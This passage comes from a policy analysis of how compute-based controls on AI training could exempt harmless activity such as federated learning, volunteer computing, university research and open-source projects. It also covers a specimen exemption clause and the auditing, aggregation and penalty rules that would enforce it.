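$$\frac{10^{22}}{6 \times 10^8} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

tokens, or 17 trillion, to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP. Few developers would spend so much text on so small a model. A parameter limit needs one precaution, because small models can be parts of a large one. In 2024 Google DeepMind's DiPaCo system trained 256 overlapping paths of 150 million parameters each, and together they outperformed a single model with about a billion. The limit should therefore apply to all the components that a developer trains for joint use. Agora's participants, for instance, each hold one of seven slices,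 but it is the size of the whole model that counts.

The size of the updates is a poor criterion, because compression can make a large language model's updates about as small as the tumour model's. A limit strict enough to catch the language model would also catch hospitals that don't compress their updates.

### The memory amendment

Another size limit applies to hardware. The treaty draft's definition of a cluster originally counted only computing speed, which left a gap for older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 cards are slightly slower than 16 H100s, but they hold 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s. More memory lets each site train a larger model, so the owner loses less efficiency by keeping the sites separate. MIRI therefore added a memory limit, and a cluster now needs registration if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory.

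Rahman's paper finds that the memory limit would reduce the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, and raise the cost of an illicit $10^{25}$ FLOP model by roughly 50%. MIRI's blog post announcing the amendment says that the cost nearly doubles. That post, which appeared before the full paper, refers only to "frontier-scale models", so it may describe a larger run. Both estimate that about five times as many sites would be needed. If the cost without the limit is 31 million dollars, it would rise to about 46 million by the first estimate and close to 60 million by the second. A company that could afford 46 million could probably afford 60 million, so the extra sites and the people needed to run them matter more than the price.

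Rahman describes the collateral burden as minimal because ordinary workstations, single eight-card servers and rendering farms stay below the limit. Rahman also says that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which contradicts the paper's own limit of 1,280. A university laboratory could own 50 of the larger A100s without registering under the higher figure, but only 16, or two standard servers, under the lower one. Even one eight-card server can exceed 1,280 gigabytes. Eight of AMD's MI300X, a data-centre card from 2023 with 192 gigabytes, hold 1,536 gigabytes, although their combined speed is only about two thirds of the limit on speed.

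Gaming cards raise a further question. Fifty-four cards with 24 gigabytes each hold

$$54 \times 24 = 1{,}296\ \text{gigabytes},$$

just above the limit. If they are RTX 4090s, the memory makes no difference, because 48 of those cards already exceed the speed limit. But 54 of the older RTX 3090s have less than half the permitted speed, so whether their owner must register depends on whether their memory counts.

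The amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which ordinarily includes the memory on any graphics card. MIRI's explanation and Rahman's recommendation both refer to high-bandwidth memory, a stacked type found on data-centre chips, and Rahman explicitly excludes rendering farms whose cards use the ordinary type, GDDR. The 54 cards would therefore count under the definition but not under the explanation. The definition is just as unclear about phones, whose AI processors share the phone's main memory. If that memory counts, 160 phones with 8 gigabytes each would reach 1,280 gigabytes.

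Writing "high-bandwidth memory" into the definition would exempt gaming cards and phones from the memory limit, though not from the speed limit. It would also exempt a cluster of 14 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, which exceeds 1,280 gigabytes because each card has 96 gigabytes of GDDR. Counting every card with more than, say, 48 gigabytes of any type of memory could close most of this gap. Purchase records and an inventory of the machine room would show whether an owner had stayed below the limit.

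### Exempting research by its purpose

A purpose exemption depends on what the training is for, and the EU's AI Act has two. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it reaches the market or enters service, except testing in real-world conditions.

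The second exclusion, Article 2(8), works in the AI Act because the act mainly regulates products. It would defeat a control on training, because all training takes place before release. A company building the largest model in the world could describe the whole run as development and be exempt. A training control that borrows language from the AI Act should leave this exclusion out.

Article 2(6) is narrower and would exempt most university experiments, including student projects that train models only to study them. It would not cover phone keyboards, which are commercial products. A hospital federation would qualify during its study but could lose the exemption when its members began using the model on patients. Ending the exemption then makes sense in a product law, because patients need protection from a faulty tumour detector. In a training control, the same rule would exempt the detector's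 first training run but not the next year's retraining, although the two runs were practically identical.

Governments have tightened rules for some purposes. Executive Order 14110 required reports on most training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at $10^{23}$, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters feared that such models could help someone design a pathogen. A blanket exemption for medical or biological research would remove oversight from the models that worried them most, so a medical exemption should name the permitted uses, such as reading scans or matching patients to trials.

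Developers can easily invent a purpose that qualifies for an exemption. A start-up could describe its chatbot as a study of language learning, and an investigator could not disprove this from the chips' power readings. The investigator would have to look at who paid for the training run, who received the weights, and whether anyone was preparing to sell the model.

The training data are better evidence because they limit what a model can do. A network trained only on labelled brain scans can outline tumours but cannot write software. An exemption for "models trained only on medical images to produce measurements or diagnoses" would be fairly safe, and an inspector could check it from the model's inputs and outputs without seeing patients' records. A condition on training data would not work for hospitals that fine-tune language models on clinical notes, because those models begin with general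 abilities and keep most of them. These projects need a size limit or individual approval.

### Exempting universities

New York's RAISE Act exempts by institution. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She later signed a bill amending it, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

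Section 1426 of the final text has two exceptions. The first covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. The second has no research condition and covers Empire AI, a consortium that runs a shared computing centre for the state's research institutions, and an associated institute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53, which the amended act otherwise follows closely, has no academic exemption.

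At present the difference hardly matters. Both laws apply above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and 300 H100s would need about 27 years to get there. Most of the duties also fall only on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The exemption deserves attention mainly because other drafters may copy it into a rule with a much lower threshold, where its wording would start to have consequences:

- It names colleges and universities in New York. A university in New Jersey that trained a model together with one in New York would not be exempt.
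- It covers research "regarding" AI models. A computer scientist who studies training methods clearly qualifies, but a biologist who trains a model to study proteins might not.
- It doesn't mention hospitals. Memorial Sloan Kettering has a small graduate school, but it is mainly a cancer centre, and most hospitals in a federation have no such school.
- It gives nothing to independent researchers or non-profit laboratories. The Allen Institute for AI, which trained OLMo, is not a university.

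The act also defines a "person" to include any non-governmental "group of persons acting in concert", so the members of a federation could together count as one developer even if only some of them were exempt. A drafter could prevent this by exempting projects led by an eligible institution, and by listing teaching hospitals and non-profit research institutes as eligible.

The main attraction of exempting institutions is that their status is easy to verify. Accreditation bodies publish lists, and a cluster's staff know whose accounts they have opened. But regulators can learn little about the training from that status. A company could sponsor a professorship, have the university train a large model and then take over the weights. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by providing that anyone who received all of a developer's rights in a model also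 took on the developer's duties. The final text has no such clause, and a rule with a lower threshold would need one.

Sponsorship contracts would reveal most abuse of this kind. An investigator should look for exclusive rights to the weights, long bans on publication, and company employees who decide what to train. Ordinary industry funding, which supports much legitimate research, usually lacks at least some of these features. Limiting the exemption by size would also be sensible. Without a ceiling, Princeton's cluster could pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in 97 days without telling anyone, and a government that had banned everyone else from doing so would be unlikely to accept this.

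### Exempting open-source projects

The AI Act also gives open-source developers lighter duties. Providers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts providers from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

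The Commission's guidelines add two conditions that matter in practice. They normally treat a model as general-purpose only if training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. And they deny the exemption to licences that restrict who may use the model or that are part of a scheme to make money from it. The results for the runs discussed earlier differ considerably:

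| Model | Position under these rules |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Below the Commission's usual $10^{23}$ FLOP line, so probably no duties |
| Covenant-72B | A general-purpose model, exempt from two of the four duties if its release meets the conditions |
| OLMo 2 32B | The same |
| Llama 3 405B | No exemption, because it exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP and its licence restricts very large companies |
| A model trained with Agora | No exemption, because nobody publishes the complete weights |

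Federated learning gains almost nothing from this design. Google does not publish its keyboard models, and hospitals may have good reason to keep a model private if someone could extract patient information from it.

The larger problem for a control on training is that the authority must decide whether a run is lawful before it starts, but a developer earns open-source status only by releasing the finished model. A project could promise to publish everything, finish training and then sell the model to one buyer. Regular publication during the run would make this harder. If the project released a saved copy of the weights every week, with a record of the data used so far, outsiders could check that it was keeping its promise, and a missed release would be an early sign of abuse. However, nobody can recall weights once they are public. A government that fears the models themselves will see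 this as a reason to be stricter with open projects, while one that mainly fears secret development may find the openness reassuring.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, offers a more useful legal model for open-source software. It recognises open-source stewards, organisations such as software foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain problems, but authorities cannot fine them for failing to do so. Programmers who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties. A training control could treat maintainers of general training frameworks the same way, requiring them to answer an authority's questions and publish a contact address, but not to find out what every user is training. A maintainer that also runs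 a training network should lose this status, because it then acts as a coordinator.

Such a regime can be loosened over time, as American export rules for encryption were. From 2000, developers could publish encryption source code after notifying the government, and since 2021 most have not had to notify it.

### Approving individual projects

An authority could also approve named projects, with the approval covering everyone who takes part in them. BOINC already has some of the tools this would need. Each project's staff use a private key to sign every program they distribute, and a volunteer's computer checks the signature with the matching public key before running the program. BOINC advises projects to keep the private key on a computer that never connects to a network, so that a hacker who takes over the project's server cannot send malicious programs to volunteers.

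Approval could build on this in four steps:

1. The coordinator tells the authority the model's size, the planned amount of training, the program's version and whom to contact.
2. The authority signs a statement that contains these details and a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The participant's software checks both the statement and the program before it starts work.
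4. The coordinator needs a new signature if the program changes or the run is to grow beyond the approved limit.

A signature proves where a program came from but not what it does. BOINC signs programs but not the input files for each task, which is sensible for simulations because a project may send out millions of these files. In AI training, however, an input file could set the model's size. A project could get approval for a program that trains a one-billion-parameter translation model on 20 billion tokens, about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and then use the same signed program to train a model 70 times as large. The signature would therefore have to cover the settings that determine the total computation, and the volunteer's software would have to refuse any other settings.

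Approval could spare any of the harmless activities, including the few that other designs handle badly, such as a hospital federation training a large language model. It would best suit long-lived projects such as Folding@home, which could apply once and renew every year or two. It would suit university clusters less well because their users start new experiments every day, and a student who had to wait a month for approval would probably choose a different topic. An authority could reduce the work by approving whole classes of projects, such as any run that used a recognised medical imaging program to train a model with fewer than 100 million parameters.

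A network that was decentralized in the strict sense used by Kryś and colleagues could not apply for approval, because it would have no coordinator to describe the run or accept the conditions. Requiring approval would therefore effectively ban such networks, and a legislature should decide openly whether to do that.

A public list of signatures would make abuse easier to discover. Volunteers could compare the program on their computers with the listed fingerprint, and programmers could check that the published source code produces exactly the same file. If the coordinator also published a running total of operations, everyone in the network could see whether it had passed its approved limit. Because approval gives officials considerable power over research, they should have to give reasons for a refusal and decide within a fixed period. If they missed the deadline, a small project could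 go ahead.

### Safe harbours for participants

The previous designs exempt an activity, whereas a safe harbour protects a person even if the activity turns out to be unlawful. This suits volunteers because they cannot check a project's claims. According to MIRI, the treaty draft already includes a safe harbour for researchers who report illegal operations. A volunteer who never suspected anything needs similar protection.

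The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 is a helpful precedent. It shields volunteers for non-profit organisations and public bodies from liability for harm they cause through ordinary carelessness while acting within their responsibilities. It doesn't cover gross negligence or wilful crimes, and it doesn't protect the organisation. People who receive more than 500 dollars a year in value beyond their expenses don't count as volunteers. The act concerns civil claims for harm and would not stop a prosecution for illegal training, but its structure would work well for a training exemption. A similar payment limit would protect BOINC volunteers who earned a little Gridcoin, but not people who rented their machines to a network as a business.

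American copyright law protects a website that hosts users' files if it promptly removes infringing material after receiving a notice, and anyone who knowingly sends a false notice can be liable for the damage. Liability for false notices would be worth copying, because a rival or opponent of a project could otherwise frighten away its volunteers with invented warnings. For training networks, it would be simpler to recognise only notices from the authority.

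Combining these elements, a participant would be protected who:

- used their own machine, or had permission to use someone else's;
- had no power to choose the model, enlarge the run or admit other machines;
- supplied no more than a small share of the computing power;
- stopped within a fixed period, such as 14 days, after an official notice.

The third condition deals with the most likely abuse, in which an organiser or a large investor claims to be an ordinary participant. Suppose the limit were 1% of a run of $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Someone with eight H100s could work on the run for 40 days before exceeding it, which seems generous for a volunteer. The owner of the gaming card in the earlier example would contribute only a hundredth of the limit. An organiser could split a large contribution among fake accounts, but payments, network addresses and administrator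 rights would often link them.

The protection should be written into legislation. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced it would not charge security researchers who break into systems in good faith to find flaws. But the policy creates no rights, does not bind state prosecutors and could change with the next administration.

A safe harbour does little for Google, a lead hospital or the owner of a university cluster, because they control their training. It also lets the network keep running until enough participants leave. A government that adopts one must deal with the organisers by other means.

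### Mueller's objection

All these exemptions assume that a law can separate AI training from other computing, or at least harmful training from harmless training. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, rejects that assumption. The objection already raised against traffic monitoring, that AI is just ordinary computing, applies to every kind of control. He argues that a government that wants to control AI must end up controlling chips, cloud companies, internet traffic and software in general. This would, among other things, reduce freedom of expression, competition and opportunities to try out new uses of computers.

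*Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), published by Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, makes the same argument. It concludes that an effective pause would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communication technology] capabilities worldwide". It also notes that the US government classified encryption as a weapon and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from the public.

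Several of the difficulties with exemptions support Mueller's argument. The treaty draft's definition of an AI chip covers gaming cards and phones, and one of its cluster conditions may cover protein simulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which generally favours controls on computing power, acknowledges that power-consumption readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate models or molecular simulations.

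The best reply is that a law can regulate a measurable act, such as using more than $10^{25}$ operations to set the parameters of one model, without defining AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that computing power is a better target than data, algorithms or trained models because it depends on physical equipment, while the others are easy to copy and share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that large training runs are detectable because they use so much electricity, that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that operations can be counted. A threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP separates a small number of wealthy companies from everyone else, and it hardly matters there whether AI is a distinct technology.

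This reply is weaker when the limit is lower. Below about $10^{24}$ FLOP, the equipment is ordinary research equipment, and a limit low enough to include networks of gaming cards would affect computers in millions of homes. Mueller's objection therefore applies most strongly to the strict controls that need exemptions, and only weakly to laws such as the RAISE Act. It is also a reason to prefer exemptions based on quantities over those that require an official to decide what counts as AI, research or open source.

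For a strict control, a size threshold is the best starting point because it exempts the most people with the least paperwork. A safe harbour can then protect individual volunteers, and the few larger projects still covered, such as hospitals' language models, can be exempted by approval. Exemptions for universities or research are easier to abuse and work better with a size ceiling. The table assumes a control that would otherwise apply to all training and to clusters of ordinary research hardware.

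| Exemption | Phone keyboards | Hospital federations | Folding@home and BOINC | University experiments | Open decentralized runs | Evidence that would reveal abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Spared | Imaging spared, large language models only for short runs | Spared if only training counts | Small ones spared | Mostly not spared | Chip-hours, parameter counts, data logs |
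| Purpose, scientific research only | Not spared | Spared until clinical use | Mostly spared | Spared | Arguable | Funding, training data, plans to sell |
| Institution, accredited universities | Not spared | University hospitals at most | Unclear for volunteers | Spared | Not spared | Sponsorship contracts, rights to the weights |
| Open-source status | Not spared | Rarely spared | Little effect | Spared if published | Spared if the full model is public | Missing releases, restrictive licences |
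| Approved project | Spared if the company applies | Spared after a wait | Spared | Too slow for most | Spared if someone can apply | Program fingerprints, running totals |
| Safe harbour | Protects users, not the company | Protects minor members, not the lead | Protects volunteers | Little effect | Protects volunteers, not organisers | Payments, administrator rights, share of the work |

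## Testing an exemption on hard cases, and enforcing it

A short exemption can combine a size limit, a registered coordinator and a safe harbour for participants. The hard cases are projects that don't fit the usual categories, such as drug companies that jointly train a protein model or strangers who train a large language model in return for cryptocurrency.

### A specimen exemption

The illustrative text below does not come from any law or proposal. It assumes a law like the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires approval for training above $10^{22}$ FLOP and bans it above $10^{24}$.

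1. *Small runs.* Nobody needs approval to train a model with fewer than $10^{22}$ operations.
2. *Registered runs.* Nobody needs approval to train a model with $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ operations if a coordinator has registered the run, keeps a running total of its operations and can stop it.
3. *Coordinators.* A coordinator is anyone who sets the size of the model or the length of the run, or who decides which updates enter the model. Several coordinators of one run share these duties.
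4. *Counting.* The total includes the operations of all participants. It also includes earlier training by the same coordinator of the same model, or of parts intended for joint use.
5. *Clusters.* Machines at different sites do not form one cluster merely because they take part in an exempt run.
6. *Participants.* A participant in an unlawful run is not liable if they had permission to use their equipment, were not a coordinator, supplied at most 1% of the operations and stopped within 14 days of an official notice.
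7. *Expiry.* A registration lasts one year.

The exemption can err by leaving a harmless project in need of approval (a wrongful burden) or by freeing a project that the government had good reason to examine (a wrongful escape).

### Federations with private data

OpenFold3 is an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and how other molecules bind to them. Drug companies have determined thousands of such structures that they never published. In 2025 a group that included AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex set out to improve OpenFold3 with these private structures, using a federated platform from the company Apheris.

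Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 for roughly 20 days on 256 A100s. At 40% utilisation that comes to

$$256 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 20 \times 86{,}400 \approx 5.5 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Suppose that OpenFold3 took about the same amount of compute to train and that the companies' further training adds a tenth. The new training alone, $5.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, would be exempt without registration. If the original training counts too, the total is about $6 \times 10^{22}$, and a coordinator would have to register. It is unclear which applies, because the Columbia University laboratory that leads OpenFold3's development also works with the federation. The clause should specify whether a shared adviser makes two projects one, although in this case the answer only affects whether a coordinator must register.

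A government worried about biological weapons might consider it wrong for this project to escape the controls. A model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins is useful for designing drugs and might also help someone design a toxin, and its training compute is a poor measure of its usefulness or its danger. Executive Order 14110's lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences would not have covered OpenFold3, which also learns from structures. A drafter could require registration of biological training runs of at least $10^{21}$ operations, so that a specialist at least knows about them. The companies would then have to file a form, but would not have to disclose any structures or wait for permission.

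The safe harbour would not protect these companies if the run turned out to be unlawful, because each of the five supplies 20%. That seems acceptable, because a large drug company can read the contract and ask the coordinator for the running total. It is less acceptable for hospitals. If 71 share a run equally, each supplies 1.4%, so all of them lose the protection. The share limit needs a minimum amount, such as "1% or $10^{21}$ operations, whichever is greater". Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform $10^{21}$ operations in under four days. A hospital's share of the tumour model in the earlier example would be less than a thousandth of that amount.

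Federated training of language models is harder to classify. In 2024, Lorenzo Sani and colleagues at Flower Labs and the University of Cambridge introduced Photon, a system that trains language models from scratch across several institutions. They report models of up to seven billion parameters and 64 to 512 times less communication than standard distributed training. Photon is federated learning in name and method, but it produces a general language model, as decentralized training does.

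The specimen sets its limits by training compute, whatever the method is called. Training a seven-billion-parameter model takes less than $10^{22}$ FLOP up to about 240 billion tokens, and less than $10^{23}$ up to 2.4 trillion. Flower's Nicholas Lane told *Wired* in 2025 that the company was training a 30-billion-parameter model and planned one with 100 billion. With 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, these would take about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Under the specimen, the smaller would need approval and the larger would be illegal, whereas an exemption for "federated learning" would have allowed both.

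Flower's legal position would differ from one training run to the next. It would be a coordinator when it sets the size of its own model, but only a software author when a group of hospitals downloads its framework. If the hospitals exchange updates without a server, there may be no obvious coordinator, but they could appoint one in their agreement.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B took $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, which exceeds the specimen's ceiling, so it would need approval. Whether that burden is justified depends on what the government is worried about. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, so its abilities were modest by 2026 standards. But if the government wants to know about large training runs that anyone can join, this is the kind of project it would want to examine.

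The network was open, but somebody still coordinated it. *Covenant-72B* describes a validator, a program that scored each participant's update and chose up to 20 to include in each round. The project's team also decided the model's size, supplied the data and changed the learning rate during training. Under the specimen, the team would be a coordinator, as would anyone else who controlled the validator.

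The participants were not hobbyists. The project expected each to have at least eight B200s, which already exceed the treaty draft's limit for an unregistered cluster. Their contributions are easy to calculate from the published settings. In each round a participant took 30 steps with 192 text sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 11.8 million tokens. With 72.7 billion parameters, that makes

$$6 \times 7.27 \times 10^{10} \times 1.18 \times 10^{7} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

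A round lasted 20 minutes plus about 70 seconds of communication, so a participant could complete 68 rounds and supply $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations a day. At that rate, a participant would reach the safe harbour's limit of 1% of the whole run after 14 days. At least 70 took part, so the average share was at most 1.4%. Many would therefore lose the protection, which seems reasonable for owners of such expensive machines.

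The figure of 70 is a count of accounts on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). Accounts can change hands, and one person could hold several, so the share limit should apply to people and companies. The coordinator would have to identify participants whose contributions approach the limit, but could leave everyone else anonymous.

### Experiments on volunteers' computers

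Axiom, the one project on BOINC Synergy's list that trains a neural network across volunteers' computers, turns out to have been tiny and short-lived. According to BOINC Synergy's *Axiom Distributed AI*, a page on a community wiki, it ran from 23 January to 21 March 2026. It trained a system to predict patterns in streams of bits, not a language model. A week before it closed, it had 65 active users and a speed of about 5.4 trillion operations a second. At that speed, all 57 days would amount to

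$$5.4 \times 10^{12} \times 57 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP},$$

about 1/370 of the lowest limit. Reaching $10^{22}$ would have taken 59 years. The specimen exempts Axiom without any paperwork, which is plainly the right result.

Axiom also shows why a rule should not rely on lists or numbers of participants. The same wiki still listed Axiom as an active project after it had closed. Axiom's own page gives 219 active computers but only 159 in total, so at least one figure is wrong. An exemption for every project on BOINC would have worked for the other 42 projects on the list, but it might not stay safe. BOINC's founder, Anderson (2025), writes in *Using BOINC for AI* that BOINC might be able to train AI models after more research and development, and that models with about a billion parameters fit on a typical home computer.

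Community discussions cited on the wiki say that Axiom used a language model to design some of its experiments and deploy the work. If so, people did not make every decision, and a developer could argue that the project had no coordinator. The definition should therefore include anyone who operates a program that makes these decisions.

A related kind of project runs many small experiments instead of training one shared model. XeeNet offers researchers a network of volunteers' devices, each of which trains a small model for a fixed amount of computing. Ten thousand experiments of $10^{18}$ operations each would total $10^{22}$ but produce ten thousand small models. The specimen rightly counts them separately, unless the researcher intends to combine the models. If the researcher uses the experiments to find a good design for a large model, training that model counts as its own run.

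Nearly all the BOINC work that Gridcoin rewards is simulation or mathematics, so a law on training does not apply to it. If a rewarded project trained a model, Gridcoin would still not be its coordinator, because Gridcoin rewards work without deciding what enters a model. Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Covenant-72B ran, is a harder case because the scores that determined participants' rewards also helped select which of their updates went into the model.

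A payment limit like the 500 dollars a year in the Volunteer Protection Act would add little to the specimen. Gridcoin issues about 28,750 coins a day for research. At one cent each, that is roughly 105,000 dollars a year in total, so a volunteer would need to do almost half a percent of all the rewarded work to earn 500 dollars. A Covenant participant who rented eight B200s at four dollars an hour each would spend that much in 16 hours and presumably expect to earn it back. The specimen's limit on a participant's share already separates these two kinds of participant by how much they contribute.

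| Project | Training computation | Result under the specimen | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 federation | About $5.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or $6 \times 10^{22}$ with the original training | Exempt, with registration if the original counts | Wrongful escape, if the concern is biology |
| Photon, seven billion parameters | Below $10^{22}$ FLOP up to 240 billion tokens | Exempt | None apparent |
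| Axiom | About $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | Exempt | None apparent |
| Covenant-72B | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | Needs approval | Wrongful burden, if the concern is what the model can do |
| BOINC work paid in Gridcoin | Almost none | Outside the law | None apparent |

### Adding up the computation

The easiest way to abuse a size limit is structuring, or splitting a run into parts that each stay below the limit. Adding up all participants' compute prevents the simplest version. Without that rule, nearly everyone in the Covenant run could have claimed that their own contribution was small, even though the run passed $10^{22}$ FLOP in less than two days.

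The rule must also specify whether discarded work counts. The Covenant run had an average of 24.4 active participants but used updates from only 16.9. If the others computed as much, the machines performed about $6.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, 44% more than the formula $6ND$ gives for the finished model. Counting only accepted updates is better, because the coordinator knows that number and discarded work did not improve the model. The coordinator should still keep a record of the rejected updates, so that an auditor can check that they were not used.

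A rule that adds successive runs together needs a time limit as well as a compute ceiling. Suppose a coordinator trains a model with $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, stops, and registers a "new" run of the same size that continues from the saved weights. The specimen adds the two, and the total of $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ exceeds its ceiling. But the same rule would eventually disqualify an honest hospital federation. If the federation makes seven passes a year through a million patients' records with a 27-billion-parameter model, it uses $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations annually and loses its exemption in the ninth year, even though the project hasn't changed.

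Counting only the last three years would solve this. The federation's total would level off at about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. An evader could still add up to $10^{23}$ operations every three years, but would fall steadily further behind developers who train openly. Seferis and Fist (2026) use similar reasoning in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They regard a control as effectively safe if it stretches an illicit run to three years or more, because the technology will have advanced by then.

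Published models complicate the total, since anyone can download the weights and continue training. The specimen rule starts a new total when an unrelated person does this, as it should. A group could exploit this by passing a model from one member to the next, so the rule should treat people who plan to do so as one coordinator. Evidence of a plan would include shared funding, overlapping staff and an agreement made before the first run ended. One day after Axiom closed, Pyhelix (2026) announced a new project in *A BOINC project where AI designs and runs experiments autonomously*. That project should get a new total if it started from scratch, though at Axiom's size a new total would make no practical difference.

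An organiser could also divide the model instead of the training time. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe a method in which each machine trains one block of a model separately. Machines that work on the same block average their updates, so each block can have its own combiner. In a model with ten blocks, each combiner could truthfully report only a tenth of the total. The specimen counts all the blocks toward one total because they are intended for joint use. The experiments used small models, so the method is not yet a way to train a large one.

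For honest projects, these rules mostly mean keeping records. A university group would have to save the size, token count and starting weights of each run for three years, which its training software can do automatically. Old models are a bigger problem, because a doctoral student may not know how much computation a predecessor used. The rule could accept a reasonable estimate made in good faith.

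### Duties, audits and penalties

As with liability, most duties should fall on whoever combines the updates. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralisation that help identify them. In algorithmic centralisation, all synchronisation passes through one server. In operational centralisation, an organisation tells each machine what to do and monitors it. Either should make someone a coordinator, since otherwise an organiser could escape these duties by handing the averaging to the participants while controlling everything else.

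The coordinator may change during a run. The team behind Covenant-72B later left Bittensor and accused one of its founders, Jacob Steeves, of exercising far more control than the network admitted. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that the team's complaints included suspended payments and lost moderation rights, and that nobody had independently confirmed the complaints. If a registered coordinator leaves, the network should have to pause or name a successor within, say, seven days. The definition of a coordinator should not include everyone who controls payments, because that could make every Gridcoin voter a coordinator of scientific projects they merely chose to support.

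Audits can be light if they check only total training compute. An auditor needs the number of parameters, the number of accepted updates and the number of tokens used for each update. For an open network, much of this is public. The Covenant team counted its own participants from blockchain records, and participants could see where the updates were stored. For the OpenFold3 companies, the platform's logs should be enough, so auditors don't need to see any secret protein structures.

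If the logs look false, an auditor may want to repeat part of the training. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)* proposes a data centre that several governments have verified and that can run computations without revealing the data. A drug company might accept this more readily than giving an inspector a copy of its files. But the proposal is for verifying international agreements and would need substantial investment, so a national law should not depend on it.

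A penalty deters false declarations only if it outweighs the expected gain. Suppose the authority audits 10% of registered projects each year and an audit detects a false total 80% of the time. The chance of being caught in any year is

$$0.10 \times 0.80 = 8\%.$$

A fine would have to be at least $1/0.08 = 12.5$ times the gain to make lying for one year unprofitable, or 12.5 million dollars for a company that avoids a million dollars in delays. A volunteer project with no assets would ignore such a fine, so the authority should also be able to bar its organisers from registering again. Severe penalties should apply only to people who knew their figures were false or deliberately avoided checking. A coordinator who finds an error should have 30 days to correct it without a penalty. Otherwise, a cautious university might hire a lawyer to check every estimate.

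Random audits keep the average burden low. If an audit takes 20 hours of a coordinator's time and each project has a 10% chance of being audited each year, coordinators would spend an average of two hours a year on audits, though those selected would spend the full 20. Auditing only suspicious projects would catch more abuse per audit, but dishonest coordinators could then learn how to avoid suspicion. Combining random and targeted audits avoids relying on either alone.

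### Expiry and review

Annual expiry removes dead projects from the register, which would have helped with Axiom. Renewal should take an hour or two if nothing has changed. The authority should send a reminder and allow a grace period, so that a hospital's training doesn't become illegal because someone missed an email.

The size limits also need review, because better algorithms make the same number of operations more productive. Scher and colleagues would allow the treaty's thresholds to change after it takes effect. But the exemption should not expire automatically. A 2015 US law that protected companies from liability for sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Companies lost that protection for six weeks, until Congress temporarily restored it in November. The authority should have to publish new evidence and propose changes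 by a set review date, with the old exemption staying in force until new limits replace it.

| Safeguard | Assumed cost to an honest project | Who would find it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Running total for all participants | A day to set up, then almost nothing | Small projects with unusual software |
| Counting successive runs | Keeping records for three years | Groups that inherit old models |
| Duties on the coordinator | Five hours for the first registration | Networks without a legal entity |
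| Spot audits | Two hours a year on average, 20 if selected | Volunteer-run projects |
| Penalties for false declarations | Occasional legal advice | Universities with cautious lawyers |
| Annual expiry | An hour or two a year | Projects with no permanent staff |

### What banks can teach about splitting

Seferis and Fist compare splitting training runs to structuring in finance. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they add together transactions by or for the same person on the same business day. Deliberately splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money is legal. A training law could likewise set a threshold, a rule for adding runs together, a period over which to add them, and an offence of evasion.

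Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud companies could do for training what banks do for cash. Their method has three steps:

1. The provider measures each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. It labels the job as potential training if any one of these exceeds a threshold, and as training if all three do.
2. It adds up each customer's jobs, including jobs that follow one another and parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data.
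3. It refers the customer for inspection if the combined operations or speed are too high.

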